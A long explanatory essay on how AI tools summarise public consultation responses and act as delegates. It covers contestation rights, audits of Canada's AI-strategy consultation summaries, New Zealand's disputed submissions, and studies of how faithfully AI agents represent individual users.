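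Letting residents correct only their own entries limits the damage, because the households cannot change what the drivers said. But errors in the drivers' entries would remain, so the council should also check a random sample of entries that nobody has complained about. For disputes like where to build roads, Pettit favours a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of perhaps 300 people study and discuss the question before giving their opinions.

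Zaghouani proposes limiting the number of objections, though nobody has yet tested this design. Each participant may challenge three clauses per round, and members of under-represented groups may challenge more. One suggested formula is 3 + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of all participants. For the twelve people who care about disabled access, *p* is 12/200 = 0.06, which gives each of them 4.88 challenges. The limit prevents a few people from overloading the system, but extra challenges don't help someone who lacks the time to object or doesn't know how. Zaghouani accepts that people with more time and digital skill may still dominate and that an adjusted formula cannot guarantee inclusion.

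Shifting the work away from the person being represented would probably help more. In *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui argue that people need to know how to challenge a system before they can do so, and that the burden of proof should fall on its operator. On that view, the resident would only have to say that her entry is wrong, and the council would have to show that it is right. Organisations can also object on people's behalf. Pettit suspects that campaign groups matter more than elected politicians in challenging governments, which have to anticipate the groups' complaints. A disability charity could read the draft for people who will never open it, although the charity would then be claiming to speak for them too.

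### When a summary becomes the group's view

Writing in Reboot Democracy in August 2026, Beth Simone Noveck argues that automated synthesis is not neutral, because every compression determines what institutions learn. She sets five standards for AI-assisted listening. It should be faithful to what people said, preserve plurality and disagreement, let readers trace its findings to the evidence, allow the people represented to contest it, and connect clearly to consequential decisions.

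In the road consultation, a summary that met these standards would keep the condition the resident attached to her support and report conditional supporters separately from outright opponents. Councillors could trace the total back to her response, and she could object to how it was recorded. The council would also say what difference the responses had made. The standards support one another. Without traceability, she would struggle to show that her entry was wrong, and if nobody acts on the summary, correcting it is pointless. Noveck warns that listening without action produces cynicism.

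Noveck also points out that governments already collect far more comments than they can process, so many of them get no response. An imperfect synthesis that people can challenge may well be better than leaving comments unread.

Saward argues that every description of a group is a claim about it. If so, a summary can change what it describes. Suppose the phrase "inclusive design" stays in Zaghouani's transport statement. Planners will treat it as what disabled passengers asked for, journalists will repeat it, and the next consultation may start from it. The twelve people who wanted wheelchair-accessible vehicles would then have to argue against their own reported position. They have a reason to help word the statement besides catching errors, because the wording will help determine what counts as their view from then on.

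Deciding who may object for the group is harder. The twelve may disagree among themselves, and one articulate member could replace the model's distortion with her own. She can report what she meant more reliably than what the other eleven meant. In Zaghouani's example, one participant chooses the new phrasing from three options the system offers, and the others get a say only when all participants vote on the final statement. Showing all twelve the new wording before adopting it would be safer.

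A summary can leave out minority views without anyone noticing. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, points out that the usual checks look for faults in what a summary contains, so a fluent summary with no invented claims can pass them despite such omissions. Mahajan measured how closely two official summaries of a Canadian consultation on AI matched the responses in meaning. The responses furthest from the summaries came disproportionately from groups that distrusted or opposed AI, even though staff had reviewed the government's AI-assisted analysis by hand at several stages.

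This is a strong argument for outside scrutiny but a weaker one for individual complaints. People who never see the summary won't complain about it, and those who do see it may assume that few others shared their view. Mahajan could detect the pattern only by comparing the summaries with thousands of original responses. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public can contest AI companies' decisions only if people can organise, power is divided, and information is available from independent sources. The same conditions would help here, because a newspaper or charity with access to the responses could find a gap that no single respondent would notice and publish it without the council's permission.

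### Three different complaints

The resident could make three complaints, each needing a different answer: that the council got her view wrong, that it combined everyone's views badly, or that it used the result for the wrong purpose.

When a council publishes a summary of what residents said about a road, the strongest complaint a resident can make is "I never said that." Correcting her entry takes nothing away from anyone else. It also holds the council only to what it accepted by publishing the summary, which is that it should report residents correctly, whatever it thinks of the road. Freiesleben and colleagues focus on decision-makers' mistaken beliefs and deliberately set aside disputes about their values. They expect most disputes over automated decisions to end in negotiation, where it helps to hold decision-makers to their own principles.

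Her complaint about a simulation would be different, because the people it describes didn't say any of what it produces. She would want the council to label the output as a prediction and stop presenting it as residents' opinion.

Her complaint may instead be about how the council combined the responses, even if every entry is correct. Pettit gives an abstract example of three people voting on linked propositions, which fits the road consultation well:

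| | Is there too much traffic in the centre? | If there is, should the town build the road? | Should the town build the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each person's answers are consistent. A tool that summarised the consultation question by question would report that residents think there is too much traffic, that they think too much traffic would justify the road, and that they don't want the road. Christian List and Pettit proved that no method can always avoid such contradictions if it has to work for every pattern of opinion and treat all people and all questions even-handedly. Someone has to decide which answers take priority. If the answers about traffic do, the town supports the road, and if the answers about the road do, the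 town opposes it.

Ben cannot claim he was misquoted, but he can reasonably demand that the council explain its method and show what another method would have produced. Pettit uses the example to argue against government by referendum, because an electorate cannot meet to resolve its contradictions and nobody can reason with it about them. A language model could hide the contradiction in a fluent paragraph, so it is important that officials can be made to explain how they resolved it.

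No individual should have a veto over a group statement, because one stubborn resident could then block it or bargain it down until it meant nothing. In Zaghouani's design, participants can force a reconsideration only if enough of them want one, for example 20% of those active. That would be 40 people out of 200, so the twelve who care about disabled access could not do it alone. They could still challenge a clause that misstates their argument, and each draft must include at least one minority criticism and list the conflicts that remain unresolved. It seems fair that a person can insist on a correct account of her own view, but can expect a statement she disagrees with only to record the disagreement.

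A resident's complaint is about use when the council treats responses about the road as support for a toll the consultation never mentioned, or uses them to simulate "residents like her". The council then has to justify the new purpose, ask residents again, or stop, because better wording in the summary would not help.

A resident who only dislikes the outcome has a weaker complaint. Suppose the council recorded the resident's condition, combined the responses sensibly, and built the road without a bus lane. Other residents wanted that result, and their views count as much as hers. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* says democracy "institutionalizes losing": losers keep their standing and can try to reverse the decision later. She can campaign, vote against the councillors, or argue that the decision serves only a faction, but she cannot ask the council to change its record of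 what residents said. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls contestation "a credible second look" that makes authority answerable without guaranteeing agreement.

A right to object can also make a process that should not exist look legitimate. Cohen and Suzor recall Sherry Arnstein's 1969 warning that powerholders can use participation to claim they considered every side while keeping things as they are. A council that had already signed a construction contract could still send every resident a form to correct the summary of their views. The summary would become more accurate, but the consultation would still be a sham. Zaghouani considers such systems inappropriate where participants have no genuine influence over the outcome.

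People therefore need to be able to dispute whether the council should use the system at all, and early enough to affect the decision. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes contestable AI as open to dispute throughout its life, and Hirsbrunner and colleagues count rejecting AI as a form of contestation. Some of this will happen outside official channels. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. A resident who refuses to correct her entry because she objects to the whole exercise is also contesting it, and the council should not treat her refusal as approval of the summary.

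## What gets lost when AI summarises what the public said?

A short summary cannot include everything that thousands of people wrote. Whether it represents them depends on which views it leaves out and whether readers can tell. Views can drop out at several stages between a government asking a question and publishing its report, and AI carries out only some of those stages.

### From responses to a report

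The wording of a consultation limits the answers before AI summarises them. In October 2025, the ministry Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public 26 questions to help it write a new AI strategy. ISED's report on the results, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), lists them. One begins "How can we enhance AI literacy in Canada", and another asks what support would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium". A person who wants less AI has to express that view while answering questions about how to have more. Some civil society groups thought the survey was biased and said they would boycott the consultation, as the law professor Teresa Scassa explains in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. A summary of the responses would leave out the views of any that did.

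Software then has to turn the responses into a list of themes. Consult draws up topics from batches of responses, so it can miss rare views. Suppose 5,000 people answer the road consultation, the tool processes their responses in batches of 100, and ten people ask for ramps at the bus stops. If those ten responses land in ten different batches, ramps come up only once in each, and the model may leave them off every list. If all ten land in the same batch, they make up a tenth of it, and ramps would probably get their own topic.

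Merging similar topics also risks losing detail, since "ramps at bus stops" may disappear into "bus provision". Consult words its topics neutrally, so a demand for ramps and a complaint about their cost could end up under the same heading.

The tool must also match each response to a theme on the finished list. In the Department for Transport's tool, several models vote on which theme a response belongs to, which helps remove random errors. If three models each choose the right theme 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right in 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of cases. But models that learned from similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so all three may classify the sarcastic "Great, another road" as praise. Voting also doesn't help if the right theme is missing from the list.

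Officials then have to decide what to count. The London borough of Greenwich tried PlanAI, the tool in the pilot MHCLG describes, after receiving 3,000 comments from 600 respondents on its local plan, an average of five each. If the council counted comments instead of people, a resident who sent twenty would count as much as twenty neighbours who sent one each. PlanAI does not weight views. The project team sees this as a strength, but MHCLG warns that decision-makers need to know this.

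These tools save a lot of money. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a British government page about Consult, puts the cost of manual analysis at up to £100,000 per consultation. In a trial covered by Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025), Consult grouped thousands of responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* covers public opinion of such tools, which is a separate matter from how well they work.

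According to the Cabinet Office, Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The comparison is fair only if the analysts chose their themes before they saw Consult's, because accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at it independently. The human teams' low agreement also suggests that many responses have no single correct theme.

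Average accuracy can also hide where the errors fall. If 50 out of 1,000 responses express an unusual view, a tool could misfile all 50 and still be right 95% of the time. Pipelines that keep links to the original text, like the one for EU consultations in *Traceable by Design* (2026), make such errors easier to find.

### How Canada condensed 64,600 responses

ISED received more than 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants. It analysed them with a commercial survey tool and its own pipeline, built on language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed this work and made sure that the pipeline put at least 90% of responses in the right category, a standard that would still allow about 6,460 mistakes. Drafters then paraphrased the pipeline's output or copied parts of it into the report.

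The report's summary of public views on education and skills is six sentences long, or about 100 words. It opens with respondents' "clear view" that Canada needs digital literacy for everyone and advanced AI expertise for specialists. Objections appear only in the last sentence, which lists job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency" as reasons for "human-centred education". The summary does not mention that some respondents questioned whether AI belongs in education at all.

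Other parts of the report are more open about scepticism and disagreement. The six sentences on safe AI and public trust mention "strong skepticism toward generative AI", and a later passage describes stakeholders as divided between optimism and scepticism. But the conclusion again describes a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance.

ISED then condensed the report again for a web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, which leaves out the strong scepticism about generative AI. The entry on trust lists calls for the government to require transparency, address risks, enforce compliance and expand AI literacy. A minister who read only that page would learn that Canadians want AI to be safe but might not realise that many of them distrust it.

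Scassa noticed a similar loss within the report. Its main chapters repeatedly mention calls for regulation, including "strict regulation" with penalties, but she finds mostly certification standards, audits and literacy programmes in the conclusion. These tools are softer and closer to where she thinks the government was already heading. She overstates the change slightly, since the conclusion also mentions strict liability laws, but the emphasis does shift.

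The report also rarely indicates how many people held each view. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an analysis by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, tried to fill this gap by counting keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Productivity, which features prominently in the report, came up in 21%, and environmental harm in 27%. The counts suggest that the public was about as concerned with harms as with benefits, but a keyword shows only what people wrote about, not what they thought of it. For example, "Privacy rules are strangling our companies" would count as a concern about harm. People may also have repeated some keywords from the questions, one of which asked how research could stay "ethically grounded".

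### An audit of two summaries

Sachit Mahajan's audit, which compares the summaries on education and on trust with the original responses, uses a more sophisticated measure based on an embedding model. The model converts each text into a list of numbers (3,072 of them in Mahajan's main model), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The calculation is the same for shorter lists, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3), for which the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

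Coverage is a measure of how close the nearest sentence of a summary comes to what a given person said. For person *i*, it is

*c*(*i*) = max*ⱼ* cos(*eᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

where *eᵢ* is the list of numbers for the person's whole response and *sⱼ* is the list for sentence *j* of the summary. A person counts as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.

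On education, average coverage was 0.514 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the cutoff was about 0.39. Suppose a teacher writes that schools should hire librarians before buying more software. If her response scores 0.22, 0.31, 0.18, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.34 against the summary's six sentences, her coverage is the highest of these, 0.36, and she counts as excluded. A colleague whose highest score is 0.41 counts as included, although the summary may reflect his view hardly any better.

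In the first version of the audit, from April 2026, Mahajan compared the official summaries with randomly chosen responses. He drew six participants at random 2,000 times, each time treating their responses as the summary and recalculating everyone's coverage. On average, the random summaries had higher coverage than the official ones, with 0.565 against 0.514 on education and 0.579 against 0.533 on trust. Mahajan concluded that the official summaries represented people worse than randomly chosen quotes would have done.

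That comparison was unfair, because the random texts were whole submissions that combined a person's answers to as many as three questions. A long text usually covers more subjects than a single sentence, so it is likely to come close to what more people said.

In a later version, Mahajan used random text of exactly the same length as the official summaries, and the result reversed. The official summaries now had higher average coverage than the random text, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The later result is the one to rely on, so the audit no longer supports the claim that Canada's summaries were worse than chance. The later version also corrects the first version's count of 5,253 respondents, which were records from 2,861 participants, 2,392 of whom had answered on both topics.

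### Who falls below the cutoff?

The first version reported that the official summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. We can learn very little about the summaries from these figures, because about 15.9% of scores in any bell-shaped distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the average. That would be about 396 of the 2,496 education records and 437 of the 2,757 trust records. Mahajan found 421 and 422, respectively.

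The cutoff also moves with the scores. If ISED had written a much better summary that raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the average and the cutoff would have risen by 0.2 too, and the same people would have counted as excluded. So the percentage excluded cannot show whether a government did well or badly.

Mahajan sorted the education responses into nine groups by meaning, and the records excluded by the cutoff came overwhelmingly from three of them. The numbers of excluded records below are calculated from the group sizes and rates in the first version.

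| Group of education responses | Records | Excluded | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of educational technology | 173 | 136 | 78.6% |
| Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 156 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 105 | 34.5% |
| Workforce skills | 335 | 0 | 0% |
| The other five groups together | 1,297 | 24 | 1.9% |

The first three groups contain about a third of the records but 94% of the excluded ones. On trust, the summary excluded 88.1% of the 193 records in a group labelled "Distrust in technology and oversight", which made up 7% of the records but about 40% of the exclusions. In the later version, low coverage was still concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and oversight.

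However, the summaries did not miss all critics. Another of the education groups, labelled "Scepticism towards AI in education", had 304 records, of which at most 24 could have fallen below the cutoff. The third group in the table also does not seem to oppose AI. The labels are summaries too, which a language model generated from ten typical responses in each group. A safer conclusion is that the summary was far from the responses of people who wanted to talk about something other than how to teach AI skills, and that many of these people were critics.

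Writing style explains part of the pattern. Responses in the shortest fifth had coverage about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar responses, and assertive language raised coverage by about 0.02. But critics of educational technology had average coverage of 0.325, 0.19 below the overall average, so brevity can account for only a small part of their gap.

Many of the same people had low coverage on both topics. Of the 2,392 who answered both, 154 counted as excluded twice, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan suggests that AI summaries could miss some people's views on any subject because of how they write. But both topics were about AI, and a person who rejects AI in schools probably rejects it elsewhere too, so people's views could explain the overlap just as well. Comparing these results with a consultation on buses or housing would help to separate the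 two explanations.

The choice of embedding model matters much more for individuals than for groups. When Mahajan repeated the first analysis with two other models, the same groups came out worst. The models agreed on whether a person was excluded for 86 to 91% of individual records, but two models that each picked 16% of records at random would agree on about 73%. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a summary left a resident out.

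### What can coverage miss?

Coverage can be low even when a summary is accurate. In Mahajan's example, someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement". The two are only moderately similar, but the summary arguably includes the point in more general terms. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a view was excluded.

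The opposite error is also possible, because texts on the same subject can score as similar even when they take opposite sides. "Schools should teach children to use AI" and "Schools should not teach children to use AI" share nearly every word. The view of someone who opposes teaching AI in schools could therefore score as well covered by a summary sentence that contradicts it.

The trust summary is a good test of what the measure can detect. Most people in the distrustful group scored below the cutoff, even though the summary mentions strong scepticism. The same sentence describes the sceptics as wanting strict regulation, which would fit someone who thinks regulators could make AI safe, but not someone who also distrusts regulators. The low scores may reflect this mismatch or just a difference in wording, and someone would have to read the responses to find out.

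Mahajan also checked which ideas the summaries kept. Software extracted 30 key phrases from each summary and about 2,270 from the responses on each topic. On education, 76.7% of the summary's phrases also occurred in the responses, but only 13.2% of the respondents' phrases occurred in the summary. The figures for trust were 83.3% and 18.2%. In the first version of the paper, Mahajan called this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression".

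Any short summary would produce the same imbalance. If each of a summary's 30 phrases matched a different one of the respondents' 2,272 phrases on education, 100% of the summary would come from respondents, but it would cover only 30 / 2,272 = 1.3% of their phrases. The real summary could reach 13.2% only because one of its phrases could match several of theirs. Six sentences can't retain most of the ideas that thousands of people raised, so the low figure isn't evidence of bad faith. It would be more useful to know whether the missing ideas were rare or common, and whether they came mainly from one side.

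In the later version of the audit, Mahajan tested whether a different text of the same length could have done better. A program chose passages from some of the submissions, and Mahajan measured how well these passages covered people whose submissions it had not used. They raised both the average coverage and the coverage of the worst-covered people, so length alone doesn't explain the gaps. The program had an advantage, though, because it was designed to improve the same measure Mahajan used to judge it, and a string of quotations with high coverage might make a poor report.

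It is also unclear how far AI caused the gaps. The first version attributes them to a tendency of AI summaries to favour views compatible with consensus. But officials reviewed the pipeline's work and helped to write the text, and nobody produced a summary without AI for comparison. Scassa points out that people put their own spin on documents all the time. In her view, the danger with AI is that describing a technical process can make the result look objective.

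### Minority opinions in a controlled test

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes an experiment in which 3,000 Americans wrote their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Eighteen language models each summarised samples of 10 to 300 opinions, three times per sample. No officials edited the summaries, so the experiment separates the model's contribution from the officials'. A small model that the researchers trained on human ratings scored each summary against every opinion in the sample, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well it represented the opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for decision-making.

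Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the weakest model to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. Given how the researchers converted the human ratings, this corresponds to about 3.4 to 4.0 on the original five-point scale. Scores improved as the samples grew to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. Newer models are more capable, so these scores may be out of date.

To study minority opinions, the researchers recruited a new sample of 1,000 people for each of two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented those who answered yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 for some models on the tariff question (about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale) and about 0.02 on the AI question.

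People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. One person argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha. Summaries represented these unusual opinions less well too, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so small group size alone does not explain the gaps.

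Most people who felt they were in a minority did not have unusual opinions, and the two groups overlapped by less than 10%. Many who felt they were in a minority sounded unsure of themselves. One wrote that it was too early to tell whether tariffs would help, and many others wrote something similar. A government would miss people like this if it searched only for unusual content, and it would miss the kombucha maker if it relied on people to say they were in a minority.

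The gaps are fairly small, and the scoring model may have produced some of them. Its scores agree only moderately with human ratings, and it might rate hesitant or eccentric opinions as poorly represented whatever the summary contained. The random groups do not rule this out. The researchers could have checked by asking the people in the minority to rate the summaries. Still, the result is consistent with the Canadian audit, which used different questions and methods.

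Proportionality would not justify the lower scores for minorities, because the study measured whether summaries captured people's opinions, not how much space those opinions got. If 5% of people hold a view, a summary that gives it one sentence in twenty is proportional, and those people can still recognise themselves in that sentence.

### When experts disagree

The volume of submissions cannot explain every loss. Canada's government also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who submitted 32 reports, and ISED summarised these with the same AI-assisted approach. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist describes uploading all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asking for the main themes and disagreements, and comparing the answers with the government's summary.

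Geist found that the experts had been much blunter than the official summary, which contained balanced objectives and few hard choices. They argued that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into products, and some blamed slow procurement and delayed funding decisions. Some thought government grants had become counterproductive because they protected companies from market discipline without bringing them customers.

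For Geist, the most important difference concerned regulation. Nearly all the experts agreed that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. But some wanted new rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The official summary reported "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulatory frameworks. Both groups could accept that phrase, and a minister reading it would not know that they disagreed about what to do next.

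Geist's method has a weakness, because he asked the chatbots for disagreements, which made them more likely to report some. A fairer test would give both systems the same instructions. The government's summary also kept some of the criticism, in milder words such as "risk-averse purchasing behaviours". But the 32 reports are public, so readers can check Geist's account without relying on either set of AI summaries. Scassa credits ISED for publishing the task force's reports and the raw consultation data straight away, and thinks all government consultations should do the same. BetaKit and Mahajan could not have done their analyses without that data.

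The two kinds of loss need different repairs. The government can add a view that a summary omits, but if the summary blends two opposing views into one sentence, officials have to separate them and state who wanted what. A search for missing topics would not reveal the blending, because the summary still mentions "regulation".

### New Zealand's disputed submissions

A government can also discount people's views after counting them correctly. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation consulted the public on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, which set out principles for good lawmaking, and received nearly 23,000 submissions. About 88% opposed the proposal and 0.33% supported it. In June 2025, David Seymour, the minister responsible for the bill, told the broadcaster RNZ that 99.5% of the submissions came about because someone had worked out how to make a bot produce fake ones. He later said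 he had meant online campaigns whose results did not reflect public opinion.

A ministry should remove fake submissions, which software writes in the names of invented people, because there is nobody behind them to represent. But when 10,000 people send a letter written by a campaign group, each of them has chosen to say something, and so has a person who asks a chatbot to help her put her objections into words. The ministry can't reliably tell these cases apart by the style of the text, so it would need evidence about the senders, such as confirmed email addresses.

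Seymour's later point is partly right, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those who do may differ from the wider public. That is true of nearly every consultation, including those where most responses support the government. It is a reason not to treat 88% as a measure of national opinion, but it doesn't answer the objections or show that they are fake.

Software can settle this kind of dispute without anyone noticing. Before analysing the Canadian data, Mahajan removed near-identical responses, keeping one copy of each, because he assumed they were coordinated spam. This hardly mattered in Canada, where it removed two responses per topic. In a consultation with a large letter-writing campaign, the same step could reduce 10,000 people's letters to one. A ministry could avoid this by reporting the letter as a single argument, with the number of people who sent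 it and how it checked that they were real.

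## How faithfully does an AI delegate speak for one person?

An AI delegate is harder to check than a summary, which officials can compare with the responses behind it. A delegate often speaks on questions its owner never answered, so there may be nothing to compare its statements with. Before calling a delegate faithful, we have to decide whether it should match what its owner would have said or what she would have achieved by taking part.

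### The same result without her

The stricter standard requires a delegate to be as likely as its owner to make any given remark, in every situation that could arise. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, call such a delegate a clone. They argue that the standard is too strong because differences in spelling and tone don't matter if they don't affect the decision. They also consider it too weak, because a slightly different remark can change how the discussion continues, so small errors can grow.

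They compare results instead. Let *π* be the way the members of a group behave when everyone takes part in person, and *π′* the way the group behaves when delegates replace some or all of them. A decision procedure *τ*, such as a vote, turns this behaviour into an outcome *ω*, and *Q*(*ω*) lists how much the outcome is worth to each person. The delegates' error is

max *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π*, *τ*], E[*Q*(*ω*) | *π′*, *τ*] )

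where E is the average over possible outcomes and *L* measures the difference between the two lists. The maximum covers every procedure, and every way of valuing outcomes, that the designers want to allow for. If the error is zero, the delegates are as good as the people they replace. Put simply, a delegate represents the resident if the group ends up where it would have ended up with her in the room.

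Suppose the resident and two neighbours vote on the road. She opposes it because it has no bus lane, but her delegate tells the others that she is worried about noise. One neighbour votes for the road and the other against, so the road loses by two votes to one, as it would have if she had voted herself. The delegate passes the test for this vote, although a council that read the discussion might offer her noise barriers. If both neighbours had opposed the road, the delegate could have voted for it and still passed, because the road would have lost anyway.

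Testing a delegate in more procedures catches some of these errors. If a mediator in one of them writes a compromise from everyone's reasons, the delegate fails the test, because the compromise would include noise barriers but no bus lane. A delegate is therefore faithful only for certain procedures, and one that votes correctly may be unfit to negotiate.

Jarrett and colleagues tested their definition on records of 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in Britain. In each discussion, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms in people's place. One participant, for example, accepted a tax on wealth but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. A small model wrote that the draft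 captured the nuances of the issue well, while a larger one approved the draft and added the participant's warning.

When the trained models replaced one participant or the whole group, the revised statements were worth about as much to the people replaced as the originals. Untrained models did clearly worse. But when the researchers replaced only one person, a second model's ratings of the statements differed little between good and bad delegates. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. A bad delegate can therefore pass the test if the mediator would also have disregarded the criticisms of the person it represents.

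Each statement's estimated value also came from a model rather than from the participants. The researchers acknowledge that people's own endorsement would be stronger evidence. They built their delegates to simulate decisions, not to replace the people accountable for those decisions.

In a longer discussion, a delegate also has to change its position when the person it represents would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests this with 498 agents, built from the survey records of people who took part in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed. Debating in groups of six did not consistently bring the agents closer to the real participants than reasoning individually. However, each agent was given only a person's age, sex, province,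 occupation and party, far less than an interview could provide.

### From interview to consensus statement

Habermolt's agents interview their users. When Low and colleagues described the platform in May 2026, it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

An agent first chats with its user and saves what it learns about her values in its memory, a free-text document it uses in every discussion. It looks through the open discussions at intervals she chooses and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It can do this without her being present or even knowing. If she sends it to a particular discussion, it first interviews her about the topic.

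The agent then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid "however" and similar phrases, because the designers want the user's position, not a balanced summary. This could suit many users, but it risks misrepresenting a resident whose main point is the condition attached to their view. If the memory contains no clear signal on the topic, the agent should say it has no clear position.

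Agents can read all the opinions in a discussion and propose consensus statements. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform chooses a winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Suppose nine agents rank three statements. Four prefer A to B to C, three prefer B to C to A, and two prefer C to A to B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so each statement loses to another. The Schulze method therefore compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, measured by the number of agents on the winning side. The chain from A to B to C has a strength of 6, while C's victory over A has a strength of 5. A's victory over B also has a strength of 6, while the chain from B to C to A has a strength of 5, so A wins.

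The result is never final, because the platform recalculates the winner whenever an agent proposes a new statement. It places the new statement in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next review it. Users' edits also trigger a recalculation, though only 8 of 91 users have ever revised an opinion.

### Whose opinions are these?

Low and colleagues looked for signs that the agents were expressing the model's views instead of their users'. They measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, using the same kind of cosine score as Mahajan's audit. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

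Some users connect their own agents to Habermolt, presumably using a wider range of models. The 107 opinions from these agents had a similarity of 0.747, so the sameness probably does not come from one company's model.

Longer profiles did not make agents' opinions more distinctive. Across 772 opinions written from memory, those from agents with longer profiles were slightly more similar to the rest, with a rank correlation of 0.15. People who write long profiles may have more in common with each other, so this doesn't prove that extra detail is useless. In the discussion with the repeated opening, all but one of the agents had what Low and colleagues counted as a substantial memory, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. An agent with two sentences about its user has to base most of a policy opinion on something other than what it knows about that person.

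High similarity between delegates' opinions is a warning sign, but it cannot measure how faithfully each delegate represents its person. If the resident's delegate and the shopkeeper's delegate accidentally swapped opinions, the average similarity would stay the same, although both people would be misrepresented. High similarity can also be accurate, since people who join a platform to discuss AI policy may well agree about it.

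The comparison between the two kinds of opinion is also not entirely fair, because users who completed an interview may have cared more about the topic and held more distinctive views. The sample of 33 opinions is also small. Low and colleagues say the result suggests that the model's own assumptions come through, and the evidence supports little more than that. Researchers could test this better by interviewing people after their agents had written from memory and comparing each agent's opinion with its own user's.

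*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) shows why asking users whether their agents represent them well can mislead. Twelve people in Britain helped design agents to express their preferences about energy use at home. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey. The participants corrected it and tried out the agent in an interview. Participants and agents then separately answered questions about five situations, such as charging an electric car.

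Most participants came to feel that their agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But the agents' answers matched the participants' answers only some of the time, and were more similar to one another, more decisive and more abstract. Fell calls participation an "overtrust engine", because helping to build an agent can make people trust it without making it accurate. The study had twelve participants, too few to show how common this is. Few people have settled views on energy, so a fluent answer from an agent could also shape the preference it is supposed to report. This would be less likely on a subject people know firsthand, such as a bus they take every day.

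### What people choose to tell their agents

A delegate can only use what its owner tells it, and telling it things takes time and means giving up some privacy. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) uses game theory to work out how much two people would disclose if each weighed the lost time and privacy against getting the decision they want.

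In their model, each person's preference is a number *θ*, and the AI starts from a default *μ*, its idea of what people generally prefer. A person who discloses a share *α* of their information gets a delegate that on average states

*λ*(*α*)*θ* + (1 − *λ*(*α*))*μ*

where the weight *λ* rises from 0 with no disclosure to 1 with full disclosure. The group's decision is the average of what the two delegates state. Each person wants to minimise the squared distance between their preference and the decision, plus the cost of disclosure.

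Suppose the resident wants 80% of a transport budget to go to buses, the shopkeeper wants 30%, the AI's default is 50%, and *λ* equals the share disclosed. If both disclose half, the resident's delegate asks for 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65% and the shopkeeper's asks for 40%. The decision is 52.5%, close to the 55% they would reach by averaging their real preferences. If the shopkeeper then discloses three-quarters, his delegate asks for 35% and the decision falls to 50%. The resident now has a reason to disclose more as well, to pull it back up.

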